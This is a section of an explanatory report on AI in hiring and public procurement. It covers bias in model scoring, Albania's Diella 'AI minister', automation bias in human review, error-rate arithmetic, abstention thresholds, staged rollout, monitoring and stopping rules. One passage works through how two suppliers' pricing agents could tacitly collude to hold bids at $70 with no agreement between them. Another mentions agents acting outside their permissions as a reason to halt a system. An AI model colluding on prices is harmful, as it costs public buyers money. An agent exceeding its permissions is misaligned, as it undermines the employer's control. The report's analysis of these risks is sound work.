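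A model could favour some suppliers without anyone intending it. Its training data may contain more praise for a large company than for its smaller rivals. The research on résumés suggests that a model may also prefer text it wrote itself, which would help a bidder that used the same model to write its proposal. Song and colleagues studied websites, so their results don't show whether models favour their own developers' products.

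The city should ask the tool vendor which models it uses and whether any bidder owns, funds or supplies their developers. If one does, the city can switch to a model from an unconnected developer and run the same name tests on both. A bidder with such a tie shouldn't be able to see the scoring prompt or other bidders' files.

Suppliers' pricing agents could also keep prices high without any agreement between the companies. Suppose a city buys 1,000 tonnes of road salt every month, and two suppliers can each provide it for $50 a tonne. If both bid $70 and each wins half the time, each makes an average of $10,000 a month. One could bid $69 and make $19,000 that month. But if its rival then cut its price and both ended up bidding $51, each would make about $500 a month. The supplier that undercut its rival would gain $9,000 in the first month and lose $9,500 in every later month.

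Two agents instructed to maximise long-term profit could therefore settle on $70 without exchanging a message, and the city would pay $19,000 a month more than at $51. The example shows how this could happen but not how often it does. Settling on a high price this way would be harder with more bidders or if the suppliers had very different costs.

The city can make collusion between bidders less attractive by replacing monthly orders with a yearly contract. A bidder who undercuts a rival then wins a year's business instead of a month's, and the rival has to wait longer to retaliate. The city can also invite new suppliers and investigate prices that stay high when costs fall. Publishing every losing price immediately helps bidders check the result, but it also helps their agents detect and punish undercutting.

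### Equal treatment and stated reasons

A private company can usually choose its suppliers as it likes, but public buyers must follow stricter rules. The European Union's main law on public purchasing, Directive 2014/24, requires authorities to treat bidders equally and act transparently. They must announce their award criteria beforehand, normally with the weight given to each. If a losing bidder with an admissible bid asks why it lost, the authority has 15 days to name the winner and explain the winning bid's relative advantages.

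Equal treatment means the AI system should assess every bid with the same model version, prompt and number of runs. If the tool vendor updates the model halfway through, the city should score all the bids again. If the system asks one bidder to clarify its plan for moving old payroll data, it should also ask any other bidder whose plan is equally unclear.

A model's hidden preference, such as giving extra points for a famous name, is a legal problem as well as a technical one, because the model is in effect using a criterion the city never published. Bargaining agents raise a similar concern, since one supplier may get worse terms than another only because its agent runs on a different model. The directive's standard open procedure doesn't allow the authority to negotiate bids. Where negotiation is allowed, it can't cover the minimum requirements or award criteria, so an agent must not have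 the power to change them.

The city will find it hard to meet its duty to give reasons if it asks an LLM for them only after making the decision, because the explanation may not match how the model reached the scores. If the model cites a supporting passage for each criterion's grade during the evaluation, and an evaluator confirms both, the city can tell a losing bidder that the winner's plan included a trial run with old payroll data and theirs did not. Telling the bidder only that the winner scored 82 and they scored 80 would explain very little, especially if another run could have reversed the order.

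### Albania's AI minister

Albania appeared to go much further than this in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama appointed an AI system called Diella to his cabinet. MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025) reported that Diella's main function would be to manage and award all public contracts, and that Rama promised a process "100% free of corruption". Diella had started that year as a chatbot that helped people use government services online.

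The government's description of Diella's role has since become more modest. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) quotes Rama as saying that the government was not delegating final decisions to it. In March 2026, he set 2027 as the target for finishing modernising public procurement with AI, according to NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026). That September, ABC Color reported that an investigation by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network had found Diella's role in tenders still unclear. The head of the procurement agency told the network that the project was still in development and officials had only just finished writing its technical specifications. An IT expert told DW that there was no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker.

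On 17 November 2026, the government presented a new model of centralised procurement (Kalemi, 2026, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*). According to the Media and Information Agency, AI will support every step while people continue to make the decisions. Rama said the government was ready to start building the new electronic system, and that Diella was being prepared to help with tasks such as evaluating bids. He also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, and promised that anyone with concerns would be able to check the process by hand (Albeu, *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*).

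Diella's appointment therefore provides no evidence about whether an AI system can award contracts well. The agency that built it has come under investigation for corruption. Prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The investigation was still under way in August 2026. The tenders did not include Diella's development, and ABC Color reported no sign that anyone had used Diella itself for wrongdoing.

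The people who run an AI system may have relatives to favour, even if the software, as Diella's supporters point out, has none. An official could write requirements that only one company meets, or choose weights that suit it, and an accurate scoring system would then pick that company every time. Albania's record suggests that ordinary reforms can achieve a lot. By Rama's own figures, the share of procurement procedures that the state negotiated directly, without competition, fell from 31% in 2012 to 2.4% last year.

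## Human review and when it catches errors

Human review improves an AI system's decisions only if the reviewer corrects more errors than she adds. A reviewer who approves every recommendation corrects none, so a promise of human review isn't enough to show that errors will be caught. Albania's government has said that people will keep making its procurement decisions, and many employers make a similar promise about hiring. In a survey cited in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review.

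### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias may lead a recruiter to reject a strong application she has read because the system scored it 41 out of 100. It may also lead her to miss a nurse's expired licence because the system raised no warning, even though she would have checked the licence if working alone.

Human review can get worse when the AI gets better, as Athey and colleagues' model predicts. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when the AI was better. Scepticism about AI doesn't reliably protect reviewers. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research in which even experienced recruiters who doubted AI tended to accept its feedback when its recommendations were inconsistent.

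### What a reviewer needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can intervene effectively only if they understand when to act and have enough control to do so. If either is missing, the organisation creates an illusion of human control. Someone reviewing applications or bids therefore needs independent evidence, time, competence and real power to overrule the system.

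For a human reviewer, independent evidence means the original application, because an AI summary may leave out the fact that would reveal an error. In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters who used generative AI. The recruiters believed they had the final say, but AI had often helped to define the job's requirements, write the guide for scoring interviews or summarise what candidates said. A recruiter may therefore disagree with a recommendation while still judging by criteria the AI helped set. We can't tell from the interviews how many decisions this changed.

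If the retailer looking for a payroll manager gives a recruiter one eight-hour day to check 2,000 applications, she has about 14 seconds for each. Spending four minutes on each would take her more than three working weeks.

The reviewer also has to be able to judge an application without AI. Surati and colleagues report that recruiters were losing skills as they relied on AI, and that the problem was particularly severe among junior staff. An employer can counter this by having recruiters regularly assess some applications themselves.

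A reviewer's power to overrule an AI system depends on how much work overruling takes, as well as on job title. If accepting a recommendation takes one click but rejecting it takes a written justification and a manager's signature, a busy recruiter will usually accept. The employer can instead ask for a short reason in both cases.

### People choosing candidates with a biased AI

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested how biased recommendations affect people's choices. They recruited 575 people online in the United States, 528 of whom provided usable data, and gave each a job description and five résumés. Four candidates were equally qualified, two of them White men and two of them Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Participants had four minutes to pick three candidates to interview.

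Participants completed the task four times for different jobs, first without recommendations and then with simulated AI recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on tests of three real language models. Some participants saw recommendations that matched common stereotypes about race and status, and others saw recommendations that reversed them.

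The table covers the better-paid jobs. It gives the share of cases in which the AI favoured White candidates and the estimated share in which participants did.

| Recommendations | AI favoured White candidates | Participants favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
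| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants showed little bias on their own, but followed a moderately biased AI almost exactly. The pattern was broadly similar for lower-paid jobs.

This differs slightly from automation bias in the strict sense, because nothing in the files contradicted the recommendations. With four equally good candidates, following the AI was a reasonable way to break a tie, and no single choice was clearly wrong. The discrimination appears only across many choices, so a reviewer can't find it by reading each file more carefully. The employer has to test the system for bias and compare selection rates across groups.

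According to the university's summary, bias dropped 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise meant to detect unconscious associations. The evidence is weak. Taking the test first changed how participants' choices varied with a job's status, but none of the comparisons between individual groups was statistically significant. The 13% is also an average over rounds with and without AI recommendations, so it doesn't show that people followed a biased AI less.

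Recognising the bias may help more. Participants who considered the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by 4 percentage points on average when a severe bias matched familiar stereotypes, but by 49 points when it contradicted them. Wilson and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias. An employer could tell reviewers which biases its tests have found, although Wilson and colleagues didn't try that.

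The participants were not professional recruiters, but those with hiring experience were no less affected. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment didn't test whether people would catch an obvious mistake. Participants were not especially careful, though, since they chose that candidate in 345 of 2,300 rounds (15%), which the researchers excluded from their results.

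### Managers who overruled a job test

Reviewers can also do harm by overruling a system that is right. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, using the questions its developer had found best predicted later performance. Managers saw the ratings but could hire anyone they preferred.

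The test helped even though managers could ignore it. People hired after its introduction stayed about 25% longer than similar people hired without it. This mattered to the firms because half of their new workers left within about three months, after several weeks of paid training.

The economists then compared 445 managers by how often they made exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time. Both estimates come from comparing managers at the same location, and the lower one also adjusts for differences in their applicants.

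Hoffman and colleagues checked whether these managers had good reasons, such as an unusually weak group of green applicants. They compared applicants who were passed over and then hired in a later month with those hired ahead of them. Green applicants who had been passed over for red ones stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants, and yellow ones about 12% longer. Green applicants passed over for yellow ones stayed about 4% longer, which could be due to chance. Managers might also have given up some retention to get more productive workers, but there was no sign of this in the firms that measured hourly output.

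Nobody randomly assigned managers to make more or fewer exceptions. The data also didn't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have occurred because a green applicant turned the job down. The result held when the economists looked only at groups with enough green applicants to fill every vacancy, which makes this explanation less likely.

The finding applies to a test that had already proved useful for the job. It gives an employer no reason to stop managers from overruling an LLM score that nobody has checked against outcomes.

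### When human judgement adds something

Kaya and Bogers found human input useful at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Jobindex's recruiters search more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, they have also seen a list of AI-suggested candidates, which they can use or ignore. The researchers analysed 58,765 jobs and compared the gender balance of the AI's lists with that of the recruiters' choices, allowing for candidates' qualifications.

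Recruiters working alone produced fairer lists than the AI did, and their lists were fairer when they deliberated more. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the AI's suggestions first and then searched for more candidates themselves. Recruiters chose when to use the suggestions, partly based on how hard the job seemed, so differences between the jobs may explain some of the result. Jobindex doesn't know who was hired, so the study can't show whether the fairer lists led to better hires.

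Unlike Wilson and colleagues' participants, these recruiters viewed an average of 106 CVs for each job, could look beyond the AI's list, and used a database that hid candidates' names, photos and gender.

Human judgement may also add more in complex jobs. Hoffman and colleagues cite research in which expert reviewers of scientific proposals added useful information beyond applicants' CVs and other measures. The hiring managers in their own study generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had few chances to learn from their mistakes.

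An override is therefore most likely to help when the reviewer has relevant information that the system lacked or misread, and later learns how her decisions turned out. Suppose the retailer's system marks Amina down for having no experience leading a team. A recruiter has good reason to overrule it if he phones the hospital and learns that Amina managed six people, but not if he simply liked her cover letter. The employer can ask for the new fact and its source whenever someone overrules the system.

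### How review can add errors

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer overturns 30% of the wrong results and 5% of the correct ones. She fixes 30 errors but adds 45 new ones (5% of the 900 correct results), so the total rises from 100 to 115.

More generally, for N cases with E errors:

errors after review = E × (1 − c) + (N − E) × f

Here c is the share of errors the reviewer overturns, and f is the share of correct results she overturns. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

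| Assumption | Errors fixed | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 30 | 45 | 115 |
| She overturns 60% of the errors | 60 | 45 | 85 |
| She overturns only 2% of correct results | 30 | 18 | 88 |
| The system starts with 300 errors | 90 | 35 | 245 |
| She reviews only 200 doubtful cases, which contain 60 of the errors | 18 | 7 | 89 |

A reviewer who improves the results of a poor system can make those of a good system worse, because she has fewer errors to find and more correct results to change by mistake. An employer that upgrades its system should therefore check whether the old review process still helps. Having the reviewer concentrate on doubtful cases can also make a harmful review useful, and she then has only a fifth as much to read.

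If all errors are equally serious, the reviewer's overrides improve decisions when more than half of them are right. In the original example, she made 75 overrides and 30 were right, or 40%. With so few cases, that figure has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the employer would need somewhat more evidence to be sure she was making decisions worse. If wrongly rejecting a good applicant is much worse than interviewing a weak one, the employer should give those rejections more weight.

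### Four ways to design a review

An employer can combine these four designs, since each one makes up for a weakness in another.

| Design | What it offers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Judge before seeing the recommendation | A first opinion the system hasn't influenced | Each case takes as long as it would without AI |
| Review rejections as well as selections | A chance to find good people the system turned away | Most of the rejected files are correct rejections |
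| Insert cases with known answers | A measure of how many errors reviewers catch | Someone has to prepare realistic cases |
| Track overrides and their results | Evidence of whether overrides help | Results take months, and many never appear |

Having reviewers judge every case before they see the AI's output would cancel most of the savings from automation, but an employer can do this for a random tenth of cases. When the reviewer and the system disagree, a second person can read the file and both opinions without being told which is the AI's. At Jobindex, recruiters produced the fairest lists when they saw the AI's suggestions first. But those suggestions only added names to consider, and the recruiters could still find everyone else. Independent judgement matters more when a system scores or rejects people.

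Many employers review only the shortlist. Suppose the 1,000 cases are applications, the system shortlists 60, and its 100 errors are 20 people wrongly shortlisted and 80 wrongly rejected. Even a perfect reviewer who sees only the shortlist will miss the 80 wrongly rejected. A random sample of 100 rejected files would contain eight or nine of them on average. Reviewing that sample corrects few errors, but the employer learns that the system is rejecting many good applicants and can then change the criteria or the cut-off.

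To create test cases with known answers, experienced recruiters can agree on the right result for some old or invented files, and the employer can attach a wrong recommendation to some of them. The reviewers should know that such cases exist but not which ones they are. If they catch 15 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between about 17% and 43%. The employer also needs to include many more files with correct recommendations. In the original example, the reviewer breaks even if she overturns 3.3% of correct results. With 200 test cases, the employer could measure a rate of 5% only to within about 3 points, which is too imprecise to tell whether it is above 3.3%. Software must also stop planted files from reaching a real shortlist.

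To track overrides, the employer should record the reviewer's first opinion, the system's recommendation, the final decision, the reason for any change and what happened later. The override rate alone is hard to interpret because a rate near zero could mean either that the system is excellent or that reviewers aren't reading the files. Planted errors can help tell these apart. The results will be incomplete because the employer can't follow applicants whom reviewers rejected against the system's advice. It can still compare applicants hired against the system's advice with those hired on its recommendation.

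Gaube and colleagues recommend that, in addition to the reviewers who correct individual cases, other people monitor patterns across many cases. Such a monitor could have noticed the racial bias in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, which could not be seen in any single file.

### When the system should abstain

A system can also abstain and pass the case to a person. An employer should consider this when important evidence is missing or contradictory, a score is close to the cut-off, repeated runs disagree, or the case is unlike those used in testing.

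To set the threshold, the employer needs test cases with agreed answers and a measure of how well its staff judge them without seeing the system's scores. Suppose it has 1,000 test cases and groups them by how far the system's score was from the cut-off.

| Distance from the cut-off | Cases | System's errors | People's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 points | 150 | 45 | 30 |
| 5 to 10 points | 150 | 25 | 27 |
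| 10 to 20 points | 300 | 20 | 30 |
| More than 20 points | 400 | 10 | 24 |
| *All cases* | *1,000* | *100* | *111* |

People do better than the system only on the 150 cases within 5 points of the cut-off. If they decide those cases and the system decides the rest, the total falls to 85 errors, fewer than either would make alone. Extending the range to 10 points would raise the total to 87 and double the number of cases people must read.

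If the AI system abstained on 15% of the 10,000 applications in the earlier break-even example, the employer would have to review 1,500 by hand. At $6 each, this would reduce its $55,000 saving by $9,000. The employer might accept a wider range of abstention on the rejection side of the cut-off if a wrong rejection is particularly harmful.

This method works only if errors are more common near the cut-off. A system that misreads a résumé may give it a very low score, and reviewers who see only borderline cases would miss that error. The employer should therefore also have them check a sample of the cases that scored far from the cut-off.

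When the system abstains, the person who takes over should judge the case before seeing the system's score. Sometimes the best response is to ask the applicant, as when Amina's résumé doesn't mention her right to work. Cases that nobody has time to read shouldn't become rejections when the vacancy closes.

### Enough evidence to decide?

An incomplete interview answer doesn't show that the applicant lacks a skill. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, tested whether an automated interviewer could distinguish missing information from a lack of skill, and abstain when it had too little information to judge. An LLM wrote 540 answers to interview questions for jobs in software engineering, customer support and operations. Some were meant to demonstrate a skill, some to reveal poor practice, and some to leave out information needed to judge. Each answer came in three versions with different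 wording.

Alsayed compared four methods. The simplest scored each answer from 1 to 4 on three criteria. It advanced the candidate if the average was at least 3, rejected them if it was 1.5 or lower, and otherwise abstained. Another method marked the evidence on each criterion as positive, negative or insufficient. A third also checked that the passages the model quoted appeared in the answer. The strictest also required the same decision for all three versions of an answer, if an AI-assisted check had judged them equivalent.

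These results cover the 216 answers in the final test. The reference decisions came from a scoring guide and annotations made with AI help.

| Method | Answers decided | Decisions that differed from the reference | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores with two cut-offs | 71% | 3 of 154 | 62 |
| Evidence on each criterion | 93% | 9 of 200 | 16 |
| Evidence and quotation check | 90% | 8 of 195 | 21 |
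| Evidence, quotations and consistent wording | 85% | 7 of 184 | 32 |

Simple scoring had the lowest rate of disagreement, partly because it left more answers undecided. Only 22 answers were marked for abstention in the reference, so at least 40 of the method's 62 abstentions were on answers marked as clear enough to decide. Compared with judging the evidence on each criterion, simple scoring abstained 46 more times and had six fewer disagreements, or nearly eight extra abstentions for each disagreement avoided. The strictest method abstained 16 more times and had two fewer disagreements, a similar ratio of eight to one.

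The wording check was poor at picking out mistakes. It caused 11 additional abstentions, and ten of the decisions it withheld had agreed with the reference. In all ten cases, the system had advanced two versions of an answer and abstained on the third, so the check withheld all three. The check did better in an earlier round of testing, where 11 of the 26 decisions it withheld had disagreed with the reference.

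Seven of the nine disagreements under the evidence method involved deliberately incomplete answers, which suggests that the system sometimes made decisions with too little evidence. The quotation check could do little to prevent this because it confirmed only that the quoted words appeared in the answer, not that they were strong evidence.

No real applicants took part. Models from the same family wrote the answers and helped with most of the reference decisions, so the system's decisions may contain the same mistakes as the reference. No independent person checked which decisions were right. Alsayed acknowledges that the results don't show whether any of these methods would work in real recruitment. An employer could test in its own interviews the rule that missing evidence leads to a follow-up question instead of a rejection, with experienced people judging the answers.

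## Trial use, monitoring and stopping

After testing a system and designing the human review, an employer still has to decide how quickly to rely on the system. The employer can limit the damage from an undiscovered fault by extending the system's authority in four steps.

| Step | What the system may do | What the employer must show first | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Silent running | Score live cases that people decide without seeing the scores | It passes tests with constructed pairs and swapped names, and can't reach data it doesn't need | The head of recruitment or purchasing |
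| 2. Advice | Show its assessment to reviewers after they record a first opinion | Its scores predict later results at least as well as the reviewers' own, with no unexplained gap between groups | The same person, and someone who checked the tests independently |
| 3. Clear cases | Decide cases far from the cut-off and pass on the rest | It makes fewer serious errors on those cases than people do, and staff can take the work back within days | A senior manager whose budget doesn't gain from the savings |
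| 4. Wider authority | Decide more cases, or cases for other jobs | Results stayed within agreed limits for months, including after a model update, and each new job passed its own tests | The same senior manager, separately for each extension |

Zhao and Wei propose a similar rule for research on recruitment systems, that a claim about a broader task needs new evidence rather than a broader interpretation of an old score. For example, a year of extracting employment dates accurately doesn't show that a system can judge which applicants to reject.

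Job performance may take a year to measure, so an employer may want to judge the second step by an earlier result. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) used a final interview in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*. They randomly assigned 1,108 applicants for technical jobs, all of whom had completed an AI interview, to recruiters who saw either the AI's report or only the résumé and a résumé score. Hiring managers then interviewed the finalists without knowing which group they came from. The pass rate was 46% for finalists chosen with the report and 29% for the others. With so few finalists, the true gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 34 percentage points. Two of the researchers also work for the company that makes the tool, and passing an interview is not the same as doing the job well. But an employer can copy the design and get a first answer within weeks.

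Some decisions should never go past the second step. A firm that makes 40 promotions a year can't gather enough results to justify the third step, whereas a company that places thousands of small repeat orders can.

### Why a passed test expires

A test result applies only to the version of the system, the job and the applicants that were tested. The vendor can change the model overnight, and the same cut-off may then select different people. The contract should require notice of such changes, but the employer also needs its own check, such as running the same 500 old applications every week and comparing the results.

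If two runs of the unchanged system disagree on 4% of decisions, the employer should expect about 20 of the 500 decisions to change. Chance alone would produce 30 or more changes in only about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year, so a result that high is worth investigating. The count doesn't show whether the system got better or worse, but the employer can check by rerunning its constructed pairs.

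Stored files can't reveal changes in the outside world. A payroll manager's job may shift from calculating pay to supervising software that calculates it, which makes the old criteria wrong even if the system still applies them perfectly. The labour market can change too. If a large competitor closes, 400 people may pass a cut-off that used to admit 60. The employer will probably raise the cut-off, and the system will then make its closest decisions in a range of scores that nobody tested.

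The employer should therefore track, every month and for each job, how many applicants pass, how many cases the system abstains on and how often information is missing. Totals across jobs can hide problems. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 4.2 million applications that models from one vendor, pymetrics, had scored for 156 employers. The overall selection rates passed the four-fifths rule for every racial group. But when the researchers checked each position separately and corrected for the number of tests, about 11% showed adverse impact against Black applicants.

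### What a cover letter still reveals

Applicants also adapt, and their use of AI can make evidence less informative than it was when the employer tested the system. In April 2023, Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short-term online work, gave many of its workers a tool that writes a tailored cover letter with one click. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, analysed more than 5 million applications from before and after the tool's introduction, measuring how closely each letter's wording matched the job description.

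Before the tool arrived, a worker whose letter was one standard deviation closer to the job description was about 17% more likely to get the job. After it arrived, the correlation between a close match and a callback fell by 52%. The correlation also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell them from letters written with it. Employers relied more on workers' records on the site, and the correlation between reputation scores and callbacks rose by 22%.

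These figures measure how much employers trusted the letters, which may differ from how much the letters revealed about ability. OpenAI had also released GPT-4 a month before the tool, so the tool may not explain the whole fall.

In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) had 343 people write cover letters or business pitches, some in a field they knew and some in one they didn't, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Experienced evaluators estimated how likely each writer was to have relevant experience. The evaluators' errors rose by 4% to 9% when writers could use ChatGPT. But they became more accurate for writers from non-English-speaking countries, because ChatGPT improved the writing of experts in this group more than that of non-experts.

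The pitches told evaluators little about expertise, so AI could remove only a little information. Across the whole experiment, evaluators put the chance of expertise above 60% for 36% of pitches by experts and 32% of those by non-experts. The experiment also used a 2023 version of ChatGPT. It is better evidence that AI can make written applications less informative than of how much it does so now.

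Claims in résumés need checking, whoever wrote them. In a second experiment by Aka and colleagues, about 21% of the applicants who completed an AI interview had listed a required technical skill in which the AI found no proficiency. A human expert who scored 60 recorded interviews agreed with 96% of the AI's skill classifications. But about three-quarters of invited applicants never completed the 30- to 40-minute interview.

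An employer can stop scoring cover letters once they no longer predict anything. If it then relies more on work history, as employers on Freelancer.com did, it favours established workers over newcomers. A short work exercise is fairer to newcomers, and holding it late in the process means fewer people have to spend time on it.

### Finding wrong rejections

While people still decide every case, the employer can compare each score with a human judgment. It loses that comparison at the third step, when the system starts rejecting people by itself. If a retailer receives 50,000 applications a year and its system rejects 45,000 of them, its ordinary records won't show how many of those rejections were wrong, so the retailer has to look for the errors.

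The cheaper method is to have recruiters judge some of the rejected files blind. The retailer picks 300 at random, mixes them with 300 that the system shortlisted, and removes the scores. Without the mixing, recruiters would know that every file was a reject and might look for reasons to agree with the system. At $6 a file, this costs $3,600. It is a good way to find misread résumés, but it can't show how any applicant would have performed in the job.

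The retailer could learn more by adding 100 randomly chosen rejected applicants to its normal interviews, without telling the interviewers which applicants had been rejected. At $200 an interview, that costs $20,000. If five pass, the best estimate is that 2,250 of the 45,000 rejected applicants (5%) would have passed, though the true number could be anywhere from about 700 to 5,100. The retailer couldn't have hired everyone who would have passed, so it should also compare those who pass with the people it did hire. Any who get jobs this way will also give the retailer a record of how rejected applicants perform at work, which the blind readings can't provide.

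Random interviews raise questions of fairness. Anyone who passes should compete for the job on the same terms as everyone else; otherwise the retailer is using applicants' time for research. The random interviews should be added to the usual ones, so that no shortlisted applicant loses a place. An applicant who just missed the cut-off may feel she deserved the chance more than someone far below it. The retailer can give people near the cut-off a higher chance of selection, as long as it records each person's chance and allows for it when estimating the error rate. It can leave out people who lack a legally required licence.

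### What 300 cases without an error show

Before reviewers check a random sample of cases, such as 300, for serious errors, the employer should define "serious error". For example, it could mean rejecting someone who meets every essential requirement and whom two recruiters would both have interviewed.

If the true error rate is p, the chance of drawing 300 cases without an error is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.01. An employer who finds no errors in 300 cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

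That sounds reassuring, but 1% of 50,000 applications is 500 people.

| Cases checked without finding an error | Error rate still possible | Errors still possible among 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |

These are upper limits, and the true number may be zero. But they hold only if reviewers recognise every serious error they see. If reviewers catch only half, finding no errors in 300 cases is compatible with an error rate of 2%, or 1,000 people. If reviewers catch every error and find one among the 300, the upper limit is about 1.6%, or nearly 800 people.

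An employer also learns little about small groups from a general sample. If 2% of applicants send résumés in a format the system might misread, a sample of 300 will contain about six of them. Six correct results are compatible with an error rate of up to 39% for that group. An employer that suspects a problem with one kind of application should sample those applications separately.

### Errors that one employer can't see

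Even with perfect records of its own decisions, the retailer wouldn't know whether the people it turns away can find work elsewhere. A good applicant rejected by one employer will probably get through at another if the employers' mistakes are unrelated, but if they all use the same model, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture, she may be rejected everywhere for the same reason. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of a group's decisions even if it is more accurate for each member alone.

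This can happen even when the systems aren't identical. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) found that training different systems on the same data reliably made the same people lose out. Results for systems built on the same general-purpose model were mixed and depended on how developers adapted it.

Buying different LLMs only partly protects employers from sharing the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided.

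They then simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers' rankings were unrelated, fewer than 1% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen LLM, about 20% got none. If all 20 used the same model and instructions, they would interview the same quarter, and the other 75% would get no interview. Some of the excluded applicants were unsuitable, so not all of these exclusions were errors.

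Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, looked at how this agreement arises. They had ten fairly small open models choose between pairs of invented candidates, and counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine models usually preferred the rival. The raw models excluded 5.6% of candidates, and the same models excluded 17.3% after post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

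Most of the increase came from the models agreeing more about qualifications, which may well be an improvement. But when the researchers varied the names and graduation dates on otherwise identical profiles, the models excluded 20.1% of the older versions and 14.5% of the younger ones. An employer whose system has a small age bias may not realise that other employers' systems share it.

The best evidence from real hiring comes from data on pymetrics models, which were not LLMs and scored how applicants played online games. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten, more than expected by chance. Bommasani and colleagues calculated that applicants would need to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

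Whether this leaves more people without work is disputed. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that an employer whose first choice goes elsewhere moves on to the next person on the list, so a shared ranking may leave the same number of people without a job, although probably not the same people. When Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with one vacancy per employer, applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better if all employers used the same LLM, because they had more offers to choose from. But sending 30 applications instead of one made getting a job only about twice as likely with the shared model, compared with about seven times as likely when employers' rankings were unrelated. The fact that employers move down the list is therefore a good answer to the fear of mass exclusion, but older applicants could still be at the bottom of every list.

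One employer can do only a little about this. It can write criteria specific to its own jobs and ask the tool vendor how many competitors use the same model for similar work. Its random interviews also help because they give people a chance that doesn't depend on the shared ranking. Choosing a worse model to be different would be a mistake, because employers in the simulation hired the best people when they used the latest models. Measuring the overlap requires data from many employers, so Bone and colleagues want regulators to run standard audits across firms.

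### Rules for stopping

The employer should decide before launch which results will make it stop using the system. By the time a problem appears, staff will already depend on the system, and someone will argue that each failure is an exception. The retailer's rules might look like this.

| What the retailer observes | What it does |
|---|---|
| An agent acts outside its permissions, or the system misreads a whole class of files | Stops the system at once |
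| Five or more serious errors in a month's random sample of 300 | Pauses all automatic decisions |
| Three or four serious errors in that sample | Checks another 300 within a week |
| At least 30 changed decisions when it reruns the 500 stored files | Holds new rejections until it has rerun the constructed pairs |
| A gap in selection rates that is over the agreed limit and too large to be chance | Returns the affected jobs to people until it finds the cause |
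| The vendor replaces the model without notice | Returns to silent running |

Lowering a numerical limit catches more problems but causes more false alarms. The five-error rule will pause the system in about 2% of months if the true rate of serious errors is 0.5%, and in about 95% of months if the rate is 3%. If the rate is 2%, the rule has a 28% chance of missing the problem in any one month and an 8% chance of missing it two months in a row. A retailer that considers a 2% error rate intolerable needs a larger sample or a lower limit.

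### After a failure

The first step is to stop the system's decisions from taking effect, including rejections it has prepared but not sent. People then take over, which is possible only if the employer has kept enough of them practised at the work. At four minutes each, the retailer's 50,000 applications a year would take about 64 hours a week to read.

Next, the retailer has to identify everyone the fault may have affected, counting from the last check the system passed rather than from the day somebody noticed the problem. This requires a log of the model version, prompt and cut-off used for every decision. Frequent checks make the repeat review much cheaper. If the last good check was two weeks ago, about 1,900 applications need another look, at a cost of about $11,500, compared with 12,500 applications and $75,000 if it was three months ago.

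Recruiters should read these files without seeing the old scores, starting with jobs that are still open. If Amina should have had an interview and the job is still vacant, the retailer can invite her now. If someone else has the job, the retailer can tell her about the mistake and consider her for the next suitable vacancy, although that won't fully make up for the chance she lost.

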